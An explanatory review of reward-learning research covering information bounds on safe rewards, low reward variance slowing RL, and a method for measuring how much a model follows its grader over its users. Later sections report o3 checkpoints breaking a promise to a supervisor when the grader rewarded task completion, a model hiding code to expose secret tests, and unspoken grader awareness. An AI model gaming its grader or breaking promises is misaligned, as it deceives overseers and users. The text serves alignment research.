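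In their model, an agent knows exactly which outcomes it can bring about and picks the one with the highest learned reward. The developers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent's best option may be about a million places down the reward ranking. A safe reward must therefore fill roughly the first million places with safe outcomes.

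Marklund and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the number of bits of information about $r^*$ that the learned reward must contain:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what people want. The divergence compares two yes-or-no variables with the given probabilities. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. With $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the learned reward must then contain at least 4 million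 bits of information about what people want, and each vote between two replies supplies at most one bit.

Whether this demand can be met depends on numbers nobody has measured. Four million votes would be expensive but feasible, while four billion would probably be infeasible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, but the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, about 40 bits are enough to pick one out. The bound also counts every source of information about what people want, including the huge amount of human writing in a language model's pretraining data.

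The theorem's strongest assumption, which it shares with the no-free-lunch theorem, is that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, so a whole group can be unattainable. But a broad group such as "the program works and changes nothing else" may be attainable almost every time, and then the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1. Their argument is more convincing for outcomes unlike anything people have considered, where a reward model has little to generalise from.

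They also prove that limited optimisation can help. Suppose some of the agent's uninformed options are better than others. Then for any positive number of bits, there is a reward function containing no more information than that, and a strength of optimisation at which the agent does better than it could with no information. They call this Goldilocks' law. It is another existence theorem, so developers can't learn from it which reward function to use or when to stop optimising. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, by asking people about uncertain outcomes, but their theorems don't cover that case.

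### An accurate reward can train slowly

A reward model that ranks every reply correctly is ideal for best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning with it can still make very slow progress. Razin and colleagues trace this to low reward variance, which means that the replies the current policy is likely to produce all score about the same. The policy then gets almost no signal about which of them to make more likely.

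They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

For example, suppose a reward model gives replies A, B and C scores of 1, 0.501 and 0.5. A policy that writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each has a reward variance of about 0.06. A policy that writes A once in a million replies and otherwise splits evenly between B and C has a variance of about 0.0000005. With the same scores, the lower bound on the second policy's training time is about 50 times as long. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would change both variances by the same factor, so it wouldn't remove the difference between the policies. Whether a reward model is suitable can therefore depend on the policy being trained.

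To test this, Razin and colleagues took ArmoRM, which served as the true reward, and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. On a common scale, this perfectly accurate reward model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five reward models in the earlier table. In policy training, the true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself.

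After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

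Accuracy also mattered more when training ran longer. The policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could then fall. A wrong ranking can prevent a good result, which low variance only delays.

### Policies that side with their grader

Even a perfect reward model scores only what a policy does. As long as the reward is correct, a policy that writes good replies because users want them gets the same reward as one that writes them because they score well, so training can't distinguish the two.

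*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model or any other process that scores the output. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking in this sense, for example if it has learned a habit of skipping difficult tests without representing the grader at all.

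Researchers measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs and checking whether its behaviour follows. They train one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards coding style A and users prefer style B. They train a second copy on the reverse. If the first copy uses style A much more often than the second does, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

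The method depends on a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. In early tests, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time, and models assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. When the researchers included the conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models aimed to please on a set of short programming tasks.

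Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader over users and developers more than earlier ones did. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also describes a test of honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then turns out to need the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often two versions of the model broke the promise.

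| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Its honesty depended mostly on its beliefs about the grader, so a good result on an ordinary honesty test would have been weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

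These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The graders in the invented documents were automated checks on code, and a reward model trained on human preferences might have a weaker effect. The strength of the trend also varied across evaluations. But training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the average gap in favour of the grader's coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

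Newer models show signs of related behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned the grader.

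A more accurate reward would remove many of such a policy's opportunities to do harm during training. But it wouldn't determine what the policy does when no grader is present, or when it expects the grader to reward something else. If developers penalise the bad behaviour they find, the policy may learn to value what they intended, or it may only learn more about what graders penalise.
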